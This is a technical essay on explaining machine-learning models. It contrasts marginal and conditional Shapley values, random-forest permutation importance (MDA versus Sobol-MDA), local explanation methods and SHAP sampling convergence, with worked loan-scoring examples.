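If an explanation is supposed to depend only on the function, we still have to decide when two functions are the same. Suppose a form asks the same yes-or-no question twice, so the features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and half the applicants answer yes (1) and half no (0). Model f always returns 0, while model g returns 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for everything else. No applicant submits (1, 0), so no test set could distinguish the two models.

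Now explain the prediction for (1, 1), which is 0 under both models. For f all Shapley values are 0. For g, the marginal calculation keeps x₁ = 1 and redraws x₂ from all applicants. Half of the redrawn inputs are (1, 0), so the average output is 1/2. If it keeps x₂ = 1 instead, the average is 0, and it is also 0 if it keeps both features or neither. The Shapley formula turns these averages into

φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(½ − 0) = ¼

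φ₂ = ½(0 − ½) + ½(0 − 0) = −¼

so the marginal values are (1/4, −1/4) for g and (0, 0) for f. The conditional calculation redraws x₂ only from applicants with x₁ = 1. They all have x₂ = 1, the input (1, 0) never comes up, and every value is 0 for both models.

Miroshnikov and colleagues generalise this contrast by comparing two distances between models. The first is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on real data. The second is the same difference on a mixture of real and recombined inputs. To build each input in the mixture, one picks a subset of the features at random, with every subset equally likely, then takes those features from one real case and the rest from another. With two features, half of the mixture consists of real cases, and the other half pairs one applicant's x₁ with another's x₂. The models f and g are at distance 0 on real data. In the mixture, (1,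 0) has probability 1/8, so their distance is √(1/8), or about 0.35.

The theorems apply to Shapley values and a wider family of similar scores, for models whose squared output has a finite average under the relevant distribution. For conditional Shapley values, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models' explanations are never further apart than their predictions on real data. Distance is again root-mean-square, taken over applicants and, for explanations, summed over features. If two models' predictions typically differ by 0.01, their conditional explanations typically differ by at most 0.01, and if the models agree on the data, their explanations are the same for almost every applicant. This holds however strongly the features depend on one another.

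Marginal values have a similar guarantee, but only for the distance on the mixture. With two features, each feature's marginal value can differ between models by at most twice that distance. In the example, the bound is about 0.71 and the actual difference is 0.25. If models are instead treated as equal whenever they agree on real data, marginal values remain well defined as long as every set of inputs that recombination can produce with positive probability also has positive probability in the data. If this condition fails, some models always agree on the data but not on the mixture. Marginal values are then well defined only if such disagreements never affect the explanation, but they do affect it in the case of the two identical questions.

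Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with continuous features. One feature always stays within a fixed distance of a curve determined by the other, as when everyone's debt is close to the typical debt for their income. Their model returns 1 inside a rectangle of inputs that never occur and 0 elsewhere. On real data, this model is identical to one that always returns 0, but its marginal values are not zero. An applicant whose income is within the rectangle's range gets a positive score for income, because redrawing the debt sometimes produces a case inside the rectangle.

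The same problem remains in practice even when every combination occurs at least occasionally. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 submits (1, 0) by mistake and one in 10,000 submits (0, 1). The models f and g now differ on real data, so their marginal values are well defined even by the strict standard. But the distance between the models is only 0.01, and the marginal values of g at (1, 1) are still almost exactly 1/4 and −1/4, while the conditional values are smaller than 0.0002. Strict existence therefore depends on whether a very rare applicant exists, which no finite dataset can rule out, and it makes no practical difference to the explanation.

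For this reason, I think the stability results matter more than the existence results. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if recombination makes no set of inputs more than M times as likely as it is in the data, the distance between two models' marginal explanations is at most a constant times the distance between the models on real data. The constant grows with the dependence between the features. In the example with mistakes, recombination makes (1, 0) 2,500 times as likely. Miroshnikov and colleagues also give conditions under which no constant is large enough, so some models have negligible predictions on real data but large marginal values.

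Their example with near-duplicate features shows what this looks like for ordinary linear models. Let x₁ and x₂ be two measurements of the same standard normal quantity, each with a small independent error, and let x₃ be unrelated to both. Consider the models

f_α = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

for α between 0 and 1. Changing α moves weight from one measurement to the other. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of f₀ and f₁ typically differ by 0.014. At an input where both measurements are 1, the marginal values of x₁ and x₂ are (1, 1) for f₀ and (2, 0) for f₁. The conditional values are (1, 1) for f₀ and (1.0001, 0.9999) for f₁. A lender who retrained a model and got f₁ instead of f₀ would see the same predictions with quite different marginal explanations.

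Multiplying the difference between the measurements by 10 makes the effect more extreme. With the same errors, the predictions of the model 10(x₁ − x₂) are typically about 0.14 in size. When both measurements are 1, the model predicts 0, and the marginal explanation attributes +10 to x₁ and −10 to x₂.

Defenders of marginal values can reply that this behavior is correct, because f and g are different functions. If someone tampers with the form and submits (1, 0), g returns 1 and f returns 0, and an explanation of the model ought to reflect that. Likewise, the model 10(x₁ − x₂) does add ten times the first measurement and subtract ten times the second. Miroshnikov and colleagues largely accept this argument. They describe marginal values as faithful to the model and conditional values as faithful to the data, and use the two distances to make these descriptions precise. If a model is a function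 on all inputs, marginal Shapley values exist whenever the averages are finite, and they satisfy Ghidini's criterion.

I think the reply successfully defends existence, but the marginal values at (1, 1) still reflect an accident of training, because the training data did not constrain what g does at (1, 0). An engineer worried about strange inputs wants to know about such accidents, but an applicant who submitted (1, 1) may reasonably ask what they have to do with the decision. Conditional values have the opposite weakness. If someone did submit (1, 0), the theorem would guarantee nothing about the conditional explanation, even though people might particularly want to understand an unprecedented input.

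### Two quantities called SHAP

Marginal and conditional values can both exist, and be stable, and still disagree. Let f = x₁, so that the model ignores x₂, and let both features be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the marginal values are (1, 0). For the conditional values, keeping only x₂ = 1 gives an average output of 0.8, because that is the expected value of x₁ when x₂ is 1. Then

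φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.8) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½(1 − 1) + ½(0.8 − 0) = 0.4

and the conditional values are (0.6, 0.4). More data will not reconcile these answers, because neither contains any sampling error. A report that gives "the SHAP value" of x₂ without further detail might mean 0 or 0.4.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), marginal values show how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take another value, which is useful for debugging. Conditional values show how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. In the example, forcing x₂ to change leaves the prediction the same, but a person who learns that x₂ is 1 should raise their forecast of the output from 0 to 0.8.

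*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal values. It applies Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and intervening to give it that value, and argues that dropping a feature from a model requires an intervention. In the paper's view, the theoretical justification for the SHAP software was wrong because it used conditional averages, but the software often gave the right quantity because it approximated them with marginal averages. Janzing and his colleagues say this encouraged other researchers to mistakenly "improve" SHAP by making it more conditional. The score of 0.4 is the kind of counterexample they use, since it credits a feature the model never uses. If x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, an applicant who saves more because of this explanation will not change the model's output.

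Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises their argument that marginal values test the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. The +10 and −10 above illustrate this. Conditional values can also reveal associations that marginal values miss. Suppose x₂ records membership of an ethnic group, and the model never reads it but relies on a closely correlated postcode score. The marginal value of x₂ is zero, which correctly describes the formula but is little help to an auditor who wants to know whether the group's members get lower scores.

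A conditional score for an unused feature shows only that the feature carries information about the output, not that it has any influence. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third quantity for people who care about influence in the world. It includes the effect that changing one feature has on the others. For the model f = x₁ with correlation 0.8, the result depends on the direction of causation. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8, and the causal values are (0.6, 0.4), as in the conditional case. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the values are (1, 0), as in the marginal case. We cannot tell from the data alone which values are right, because both causal directions produce the same correlation. Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid the common name "interventional" for marginal values because marginal and interventional values coincide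 only under certain conditions on the causal structure.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits Sundararajan and Najmi with cataloguing at least four distinct Shapley values for explaining models. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a variant that redraws each removed feature independently of all other features, including the other removed ones. For model g and the input (1, 1) in the example of the duplicated question, this changes the average output with both features removed from 0 to 1/4, and the scores from (1/4, −1/4) to (1/8, −3/8). The variant produces even more unrealistic inputs than the ordinary marginal version, but the analysts in that study rated it the clearest. Their preference is a reason to take ease of understanding seriously, but it cannot establish which quantity answers an analyst's question.

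A user also can't safely assume that everyone uses the same version by default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most commonly used open-source packages. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as having "become standard". The marginal version is easier to compute, since it only requires shuffling values already in the data. The conditional version requires the distribution of the removed features given the ones kept, which is usually unknown and must be estimated for every subset of features.

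The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests, because many of their conflicts concern how to divide credit within a group of dependent features. In the example with correlation 0.8, both pairs of scores add up to 1. For the near-duplicate measurements, the two scores add up to 2 under either method and for every α. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and treating each group as a single player. They prove that if the groups are independent, marginal and conditional group scores coincide and are stable on real data as well. Real groups are rarely fully independent, so the agreement will usually be approximate. Grouping also makes the explanation less detailed. If an applicant's income, savings and debt are all in one group, the applicant learns that their finances lowered the score, but not which of the three did.

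## Correctness: whether the algorithm estimates what it claims to

An algorithm is correct in the strict sense if its estimator of the stated target is unbiased at every sample size, and in a weaker sense if its estimates approach the target as the sample grows. The permutation estimator that paired some applicants with their own incomes is correct only in the weaker sense, because its bias disappears only as the number of applicants grows. The program that replaced x₁ with its mean is incorrect in both senses, because its estimates converge to half the target.

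Whether an algorithm is correct depends on its target. For example, a program that computes marginal Shapley values exactly is incorrect if the target is conditional Shapley values and the features are dependent.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and correctness

People judge explanations by several other standards, including agreement with human expectation and the accuracy of the model. Agreement with human expectation fails as a standard when the model relies on something people do not expect. An explanation can be correct even when the model is inaccurate, because it describes what the model does, and the effect of removing part of the input is as well defined for a bad model as for a good one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) can therefore legitimately test explanations of a time-series classifier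 that scores only 0.63 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy.

Faithfulness is harder to separate from correctness, because many researchers use the two words interchangeably. Others use "faithfulness" for a particular score. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define it through two probabilities. The consistency of an explanation e(x) is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction:

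Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

Sufficiency is the same probability among all inputs to which the explanation applies, whatever explanation the method gave them. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. Sufficiency is then measured over all photographs containing a zebra, including those the method explained by a baobab tree. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

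Neither probability measures correctness, though both are well defined. Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same prediction. This argument depends only on the sum, which would not change if a faulty program swapped the scores of income and debt. The faulty program would therefore have perfect consistency too.

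A faithfulness score also needs an estimator, which can itself be right or wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of n inputs, look for others in the sample with the same explanation, and count how many got the same prediction. An input whose explanation occurs only once counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error of this estimator is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

The sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share used for comparison, which for consistency equals p(π). The expression in brackets bounds the bias. With 1,000 equally common explanations, the bound is 0.37 for a sample of 1,000 inputs and 0.007 for a sample of 5,000. If almost every input has its own explanation, the bound stays close to 1.

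That happened when Dasgupta and colleagues tested a method that highlights every word in a film review as its explanation. Its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, since identical reviews get identical predictions. But no two reviews in the sample were identical, so both estimates were 0. SHAP's estimated consistency on a dataset of incomes was 0.02, although its true value is also 1. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95, but the rounded scores are a different explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues also construct two methods, with consistencies of 1 and 0.5, that cannot be distinguished using any finite sample.

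### A target that the algorithm cannot miss

It should be possible to state the target without mentioning the algorithm, because an algorithm is correct by definition if its target is whatever it computes. This requirement is necessary but not sufficient. Once a mathematician has derived a formula for the algorithm's limit, the inventor can adopt that formula as the definition of the target. For example, the program that replaced x₁ with its mean converges to the expected value of 4x₁². If the programmer then defines importance as that value, the program becomes correct without any change to the code.

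The programmer still needs a reason to want this number that is independent of the program. A lender might want to know how much worse its forecasts would get if it stopped collecting income data. That question doesn't depend on any algorithm, so an algorithm can answer it incorrectly. The lender can also answer it by training a model without income and comparing its forecasts with the original model's. If the two methods keep disagreeing as the data grow, at least one is incorrect, and people can investigate which number is right without relying on the inventor.

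A reason of this kind does not make the target unique, since another lender may have a different question. It also does not make the answer useful. Günther and colleagues argue that users may learn nothing new about a complicated function even from an exactly computed local explanation.

Benchmarks can be circular in a milder way. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes an attribution method named partly for the input multiplied by the gradient, and tests it on synthetic data. For the nonlinear data, the benchmark also defines the true answer as the input times the gradient, computed on the function behind the labels and rescaled to add up to 1. One of these functions contains the score sin(x₀) + x₁². At x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2, the input times the gradient gives x₁ 94% of the importance. If we instead set each feature in turn to its average of 0 and measure how far the score falls, x₁ gets 83%. A method that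 computed this second answer exactly would get a lower benchmark score. The benchmark still tests something, because the method has access only to a trained network and the data include 15 features of pure noise, but it cannot show that the input times the gradient is the right thing to measure.

### Permutation importance in random forests

Permutation importance in random forests shows what goes wrong when people start with an algorithm and don't check what it converges to. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Its permutation importance, called mean decrease accuracy (MDA), measures how much the squared error rises when the program scrambles a feature's values. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three versions in four software packages, each with about half a million users in 2020.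 The Python library scikit-learn scrambles the feature in a separate test set and measures the error of the whole forest. The Breiman–Cutler version measures each tree's error on the cases left out of its training and averages the results. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version also uses left-out cases, but averages the trees' predictions before it computes the error.

Suppose that the outcome is Y = m(X) + noise, where m is an unknown function of the features. Bénard and colleagues prove that, under conditions that make the forest converge to m, the scikit-learn and Breiman–Cutler versions both converge to

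E[ (m(X) − m(X̃))² ]

where X̃ is X with feature j replaced by an independent copy. This is the importance from the worked example, which was 8 for x₁ in the model 2x₁ + x₂. So the limit exists and two of the versions reach it. Bénard and colleagues then split it into three parts, which I will call removal, marginal and shift.

- The removal term is E[ Var(m(X) | the other features) ], the variance in the outcome that nobody can explain any more after losing feature j. Divided by the variance of Y, it is known as the total Sobol index.
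- The marginal term is E[ Var(m(X̃) | the other features) ], the same calculation after breaking the link between feature j and the others.
- The shift term is E[ (E[m(X) | the other features] − E[m(X̃) | the other features])² ]. It measures how far scrambling feature j moves the average prediction for given values of the other features.

The Ishwaran–Kogalur version converges to the removal term plus the shift term. If the features are independent, the removal and marginal terms are equal and the shift term is zero, so all three versions measure the same thing up to a factor of 2.

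If the features are dependent, this no longer holds. For x₁ in the model 2x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal, the terms are as follows. (The theorem assumes features with a bounded range, but the three terms are well defined here too.)

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Removal | Marginal | Shift | Limit of MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 4 | 2.56 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 4 | 3.92 | 8 |

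The MDA is 8 in every row, although at a correlation of 0.99 dropping x₁ would barely increase the error, because x₂ carries nearly the same information. Someone who used half the MDA to estimate the increase in error from dropping x₁ would get 4, when the actual increase is 0.08.

In this additive model, the shift term exactly makes up for what the removal term loses. When features interact, it can grow much larger. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five normal features:

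m = α x₁x₂ if x₃ is positive, and β x₄x₅ if x₃ is negative

Let each feature have variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The limit for x₁ is then

α² [ ½(1 − ρ²) + ½ + (3/2)ρ² ]

with the removal, marginal and shift terms in that order. If ρ is above about 0.71, the shift term is larger than the other two together. In their experiment, α is 1.5 and β is 1, the correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.6 between x₄ and x₅. The removal term is 0.21 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₄, so a researcher who wants to discard one of them should discard x₁. But the MDA converges to 4.07 for x₁ and 1.36 for x₄, which suggests discarding x₄. More data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

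Whether this makes MDA incorrect depends on what people use it for. Scrambling is the right procedure for Fisher and colleagues, who want to know how much a fixed model's accuracy depends on a feature. Bénard and colleagues regard the removal term as the right target for finding a small set of features that predicts well. They consider the marginal term useful for ranking every influential feature so that experts can study them, and MDA is proportional to this term in additive models. They say the shift term serves neither purpose. A drawback of the removal term is that it is zero for two features that are exact copies, even if the outcome depends on nothing else.

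Bénard and colleagues propose estimating the removal term with the Sobol-MDA, because retraining the forest without each feature in turn becomes very slow when there are many features. The Sobol-MDA keeps the existing trees but changes how they make predictions. At every split on feature j, a case goes down both branches, so it ends up in several leaves. The new prediction is the average outcome of the training cases that end up in all of the same leaves. The estimate is the resulting increase in squared error on left-out cases, divided by the variance of Y.

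Path-dependent TreeSHAP also follows both branches at such splits, but its weights are right only if the features are independent. In the experiment, the true total Sobol indices are 0.07 for x₁ and 0.10 for x₄. With 3,000 cases and 300 trees, the Sobol-MDA estimated 0.05 and 0.08. When Bénard and colleagues put TreeSHAP's rule into the same procedure, they got 0.22 and 0.13, which wrongly ranks x₁ above x₄.

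Bénard and colleagues prove that the Sobol-MDA converges to the total Sobol index even when features are dependent and interact. The proof assumes a slightly modified forest, in which each split leaves a minimum share of the cases on both sides and the program occasionally picks the splitting feature at random. It also assumes small trees, whose number of leaves grows more slowly than the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases per tree. That logarithm is about 20 for a million cases. Common software grows much larger trees, so the theorem does not strictly cover the forests most people use.

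An algorithm with the correct target can also estimate it poorly from a limited sample. In another experiment, Bénard and colleagues generated 200 features in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and let the outcome depend on one feature from each group. With 1,000 cases, the Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features highest in 90% of runs. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version did so in 33% of runs, and the Breiman–Cutler version in none. An existing method based on retraining also never did so, although it has the same target as the Sobol-MDA. Bénard and colleagues attribute its failure to its repeated splitting of the data, which makes its estimates vary a lot.

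### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

Local explanations raise the same question of which target to choose. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods follow one recipe. Each looks for a simple function g that stays close to the model f around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises E[ loss(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is random noise that turns x₀ into nearby inputs. The methods differ in the distribution of these inputs, called the neighbourhood, and in the loss. Some penalise squared differences between the outputs of f and g, and others penalise differences between their gradients. The last column of the table shows what each method returns for the one-feature model f(x) = x³ at x = 1. These results assume that g has an intercept and that the noise has standard deviation 1 in methods where its size is fixed.

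| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add normal noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | Add normal noise | Gradients | 6 |
| C-LIME | Add normal noise | Outputs | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Multiply the input by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | 1 |
| Gradient × input | Multiply the input by a number just below 1 | Gradients | 3 |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Outputs | 1 |
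| KernelSHAP | Set random groups of features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 1 |
| LIME | Set random groups of features to zero, with weights for closeness | Outputs | 1 |

KernelSHAP is the general-purpose sampling version of SHAP. Grad-CAM does not fit this approach, and LIME fits it only in a simplified form. What LIME's usual version converges to takes longer to explain.

The scores 1, 3 and 6 are each correct for their own neighbourhood and loss. Han and colleagues likewise conclude that once someone has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation comes from the method that matches it. This is close to defining every method's target as whatever it computes, but it at least shows users what they are choosing between.

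Han and colleagues propose an outside check, called model recovery, for choosing between methods. If the model is itself a linear function, the explanation should return its weights. For the lender's formula, 2 × income − debt, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return (2, −1). The other five return the weights multiplied by the input, which for the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 is (6, −1). Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data and suggest a change to the loss that would repair the others. But (6, −1) is also a sensible answer, since it gives the number of points each feature contributed to the score, and it is a mistake only if the user wanted the weights.

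Setting features to zero has a more serious drawback for continuous data, because it evaluates the model at very few points. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion at x = 1 gives the feature a score of 0, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any simple function can achieve over the whole input space. Then for every explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. For example, take the function |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. The best possible line is the constant ½, which is never off by more than ½, so d = ½. The line g(x) = x fits perfectly near x = 0.5 but is off by 2 at x = −1.

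The theorem holds because every simple function, and so every explanation, has an error of at least d at some point, and one can pick a neighbourhood that contains that point. This rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but it does not imply that all neighbourhoods matter equally. A doctor may have good reasons to care only about patients who resemble the current one, and for that neighbourhood one explanation can be clearly better than another. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

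The choice of neighbourhood also determines which methods do best on a common faithfulness test, which alters the features that an explanation ranks lowest and checks that the output barely changes. Han and colleagues ran this test on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best, so a researcher who reports only one of these tests is in effect choosing which methods come out ahead.

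### Tests with known answers

A stricter test uses models simple enough for researchers to work out the right explanation by hand. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use models that add up pieces, each depending on one feature or a few. The true explanation is the value of each piece. If a piece depends on two features, there is no single right way to divide it between them, so they compare its value with the sum of the two features' scores. They measure error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the true and reported contributions are proportional and 1 if they are at right angles.

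They tested five methods. Besides LIME and SHAP, these were partial dependence (PDP), MAPLE, which fits local linear models, and SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values. Some of the errors on real datasets were:

| Dataset and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, sum of smooth curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
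| FICO credit data, sum of smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO credit data, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP wins easily, but the test favors it. When each piece depends on one feature, the marginal Shapley value is the piece's value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare. SHAP's tiny errors are therefore evidence that the software computes its target well, but not that this target is better than the others. Carmichael and Scheirer find it surprising that SHAPR does worse than SHAP, but SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values. In the earlier example, where the marginal values were (1, 0) and the conditional values (0.6, 0.4), a program that computed the conditional values exactly would have an error of 0.17 on this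 test. Likewise, KernelSHAP fails Han and colleagues' check on continuous data because it returns contributions, and a program that computed gradients exactly would fail this test because it returns weights.

The results on 2,000 synthetic models are more worrying. All five methods, including SHAP, got worse as the number of features and interactions increased, and ordinary neural networks usually contain more interactions than these models did.

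Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether methods that predict a model's output well also explain it well. The scores from an additive method sum to an approximation of the model's output, so the sum can be treated as a prediction. Over seven pairs of dataset and model, the rank correlation between the accuracy of these predictions and the quality of the explanations ranged from 0.2 to 1. Each correlation is rough because it was calculated from at most five methods, but a low correlation makes sense because a method's scores can have the right sum even if the individual scores are wrong.

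*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small neural networks with weights set by hand, since a trained network may not work the way its designers expect. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. One test covers inputs where zero is informative, such as a heart rate of 0, which means the heart has stopped. Lee and colleagues expect a nonzero score for such a feature, but gradient × input always gives it zero. Their tests also uncovered an implementation discrepancy in a popular explanation library. Tests with known answers are especially good at finding such problems, because we can see that a program departs from its own formula without first settling which target is best.

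Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the change in the model's output when that part is removed. For images, they use silhouettes of artificial birds and remove the beak or the wings. The model has already seen birds with missing parts in its training data. For tables, they lower a feature by one step out of 100. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. They present the two procedures as the same approach, but removing a wing measures the effect of its absence, whereas lowering a number by 1% of its range measures a slope. The labels for their table depend on a sum that includes 0.5 × sin(πx₁/2), with x₁ between 0 and 1. If a model returned this sum, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.99 would change the output by less than 0.0001, while setting it to 0 would change it by 0.5. A method that correctly measured that larger change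 would look badly wrong on their test.

All of these tests except *AGOP-IxG* check whether an explanation is right about the model, but many users want to know about the world instead. Ghidini defines explanations through the model's output, but says that benchmarks should check for the true explanations "underlying the data-generating process". These two targets coincide only if the model has learned that process exactly.

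Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world. In leading journals the share was 16.1%. To test such inferences, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from known formulas, trained the best model they could find on each, and generated explanations of the models. They then checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly.

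On average the explanations did well, and SHAP did better than LIME, but the worst cases were poor. For some datasets LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5. The main cause was correlation between features, which allows equally accurate models to rely on different features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh across ten models with nearly the same accuracy.

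These failures are little evidence of how well SHAP or LIME work as estimators. In the ranking test, Wang and colleagues obtained the true ranking by applying the same explainer to the formula that generated the data. Any flaw in the explainer's definition therefore affects both rankings, and the disagreement comes mostly from the gap between the model and the formula. An explanation can describe the model correctly even when it is wrong about the process that generated the data.

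Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers train several equally accurate models and compare their explanations. Across the 81 datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the rankings matched the truth, but agreement correlated at only 0.33 with whether the directions were right. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust the explanations, but models trained on the same data can also agree because they share a mistake.

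## Convergence: which sample grows, and how fast

Ghidini asks that explanations improve as data grow, but a SHAP explanation depends on three samples that can grow separately. These are the subsets or orders of features that the program tries, the background data from which it draws replacement values for removed features, and the model's training data.

With the lender's formula, 2 × income − debt, sampling more orders cannot correct an error that comes from the background file. For the applicant who earns £30,000, the marginal Shapley value of income was −2. Suppose the program has a background file of 100 applicants, whose average income happens to be £41,000 instead of £40,000. Because the formula is linear, income gets the same score in every order, 2 × (3 − 4.1) = −2.2, so a million orders give the same answer as one. If incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, the score from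 a file of 100 applicants is typically off by 0.2 points, and only a larger file reduces this error.

Now suppose the lender refits the formula to more loans and the weight on income changes from 2 to 2.1. The exact score becomes −2.1. The old score of −2 was still correct for the old model, but anyone who took it as evidence about borrowers had a further error that no background file could remove. The total error therefore has three parts:

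score − value for the real process =

(score − exact value for this background file)

\+ (exact value for this file − exact value for the whole population)

\+ (value for this model − value for the real process)

The first part shrinks as the program samples more subsets, and the second shrinks as the background file grows. The third may shrink with more training data.

Research on SHAP estimation is mostly about the first part. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) takes the average output v(S) for each feature subset S as given, although it notes that programs often estimate v(S) from a finite sample of background cases. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) also works with a fixed v. So when a program "converges to the Shapley values", it usually converges to the values for its own background file.

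A program can reduce the first two errors together by drawing a fresh background case with each random order, instead of averaging over the whole file every time. Each result is noisier but takes much less computation, and with an unlimited supply of fresh cases the average converges to the population value. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use the same idea for global explanations by drawing a random subset and a random case together. Averaging over the data for every subset was too slow for them to run to convergence.

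### The word "consistency"

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to its target. In the SHAP literature, "consistency" is also the last of Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, a rule for when a feature's score must not fall. This condition compares the exact scores of two models and involves no sampling. Shapley values satisfy it, but estimates from ten random orders may not, because drawing different orders for the second model can be enough to lower a score.

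"Consistency" has at least two more meanings. Dasgupta and colleagues use it for the probability by which they measure faithfulness. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) calls a method inconsistent if two runs on the same input give very different results. A reader who sees SHAP called consistent should check which meaning the writer intends. The rest of this section uses the statistical one.

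### Sampling the orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, and 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Permutation sampling draws m orders at random and, for each feature, averages the changes in the average output when the program reveals that feature's value.

If every order is equally likely, a feature's expected movement in one order equals its Shapley value, so the estimator is unbiased for any m, even m = 1. The movements within one order add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the estimated scores also have the right total for any m.

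An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Suppose v is 1 when two features both keep the applicant's values and 0 otherwise. In any single order, the feature that comes second gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, although each has a Shapley value of ½. After m orders, the standard error of each estimate is 0.5/√m, or 0.05 for 100 orders.

Following each order with its reverse works much better in this example, because each feature then comes second exactly once and two orders give exactly ½. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse are always enough if features interact only in pairs, but they can fail with three-way interactions. If v is 1 only when three features all keep their values, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, but an order and its reverse give ½ to the features at the two ends and 0 to the one in the middle.

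### How many orders are enough

Convergence is a weak guarantee without a rate. A program could give every feature a score of 0 until it had drawn a trillion orders, and only then start to report averages. It would be a consistent estimator, but nobody would ever get a useful score from it.

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives permutation sampling a rate. If m independent draws all lie between a and b, the probability that their average misses the expected value by ε or more is at most

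2 exp( −2mε² / (b − a)² )

For a model that returns a probability, revealing a feature moves the average output by something between −1 and 1, so the bound is 2 exp(−mε²/2). To get an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, we set the bound equal to 0.05 and solve for m:

m = 2 ln(40) / 0.05² ≈ 2,950

This covers one feature that we chose in advance. To cover 20 features at once, we can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/20, since the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Statisticians call this argument the union bound. It gives

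m = 2 ln(800) / 0.05² ≈ 5,350

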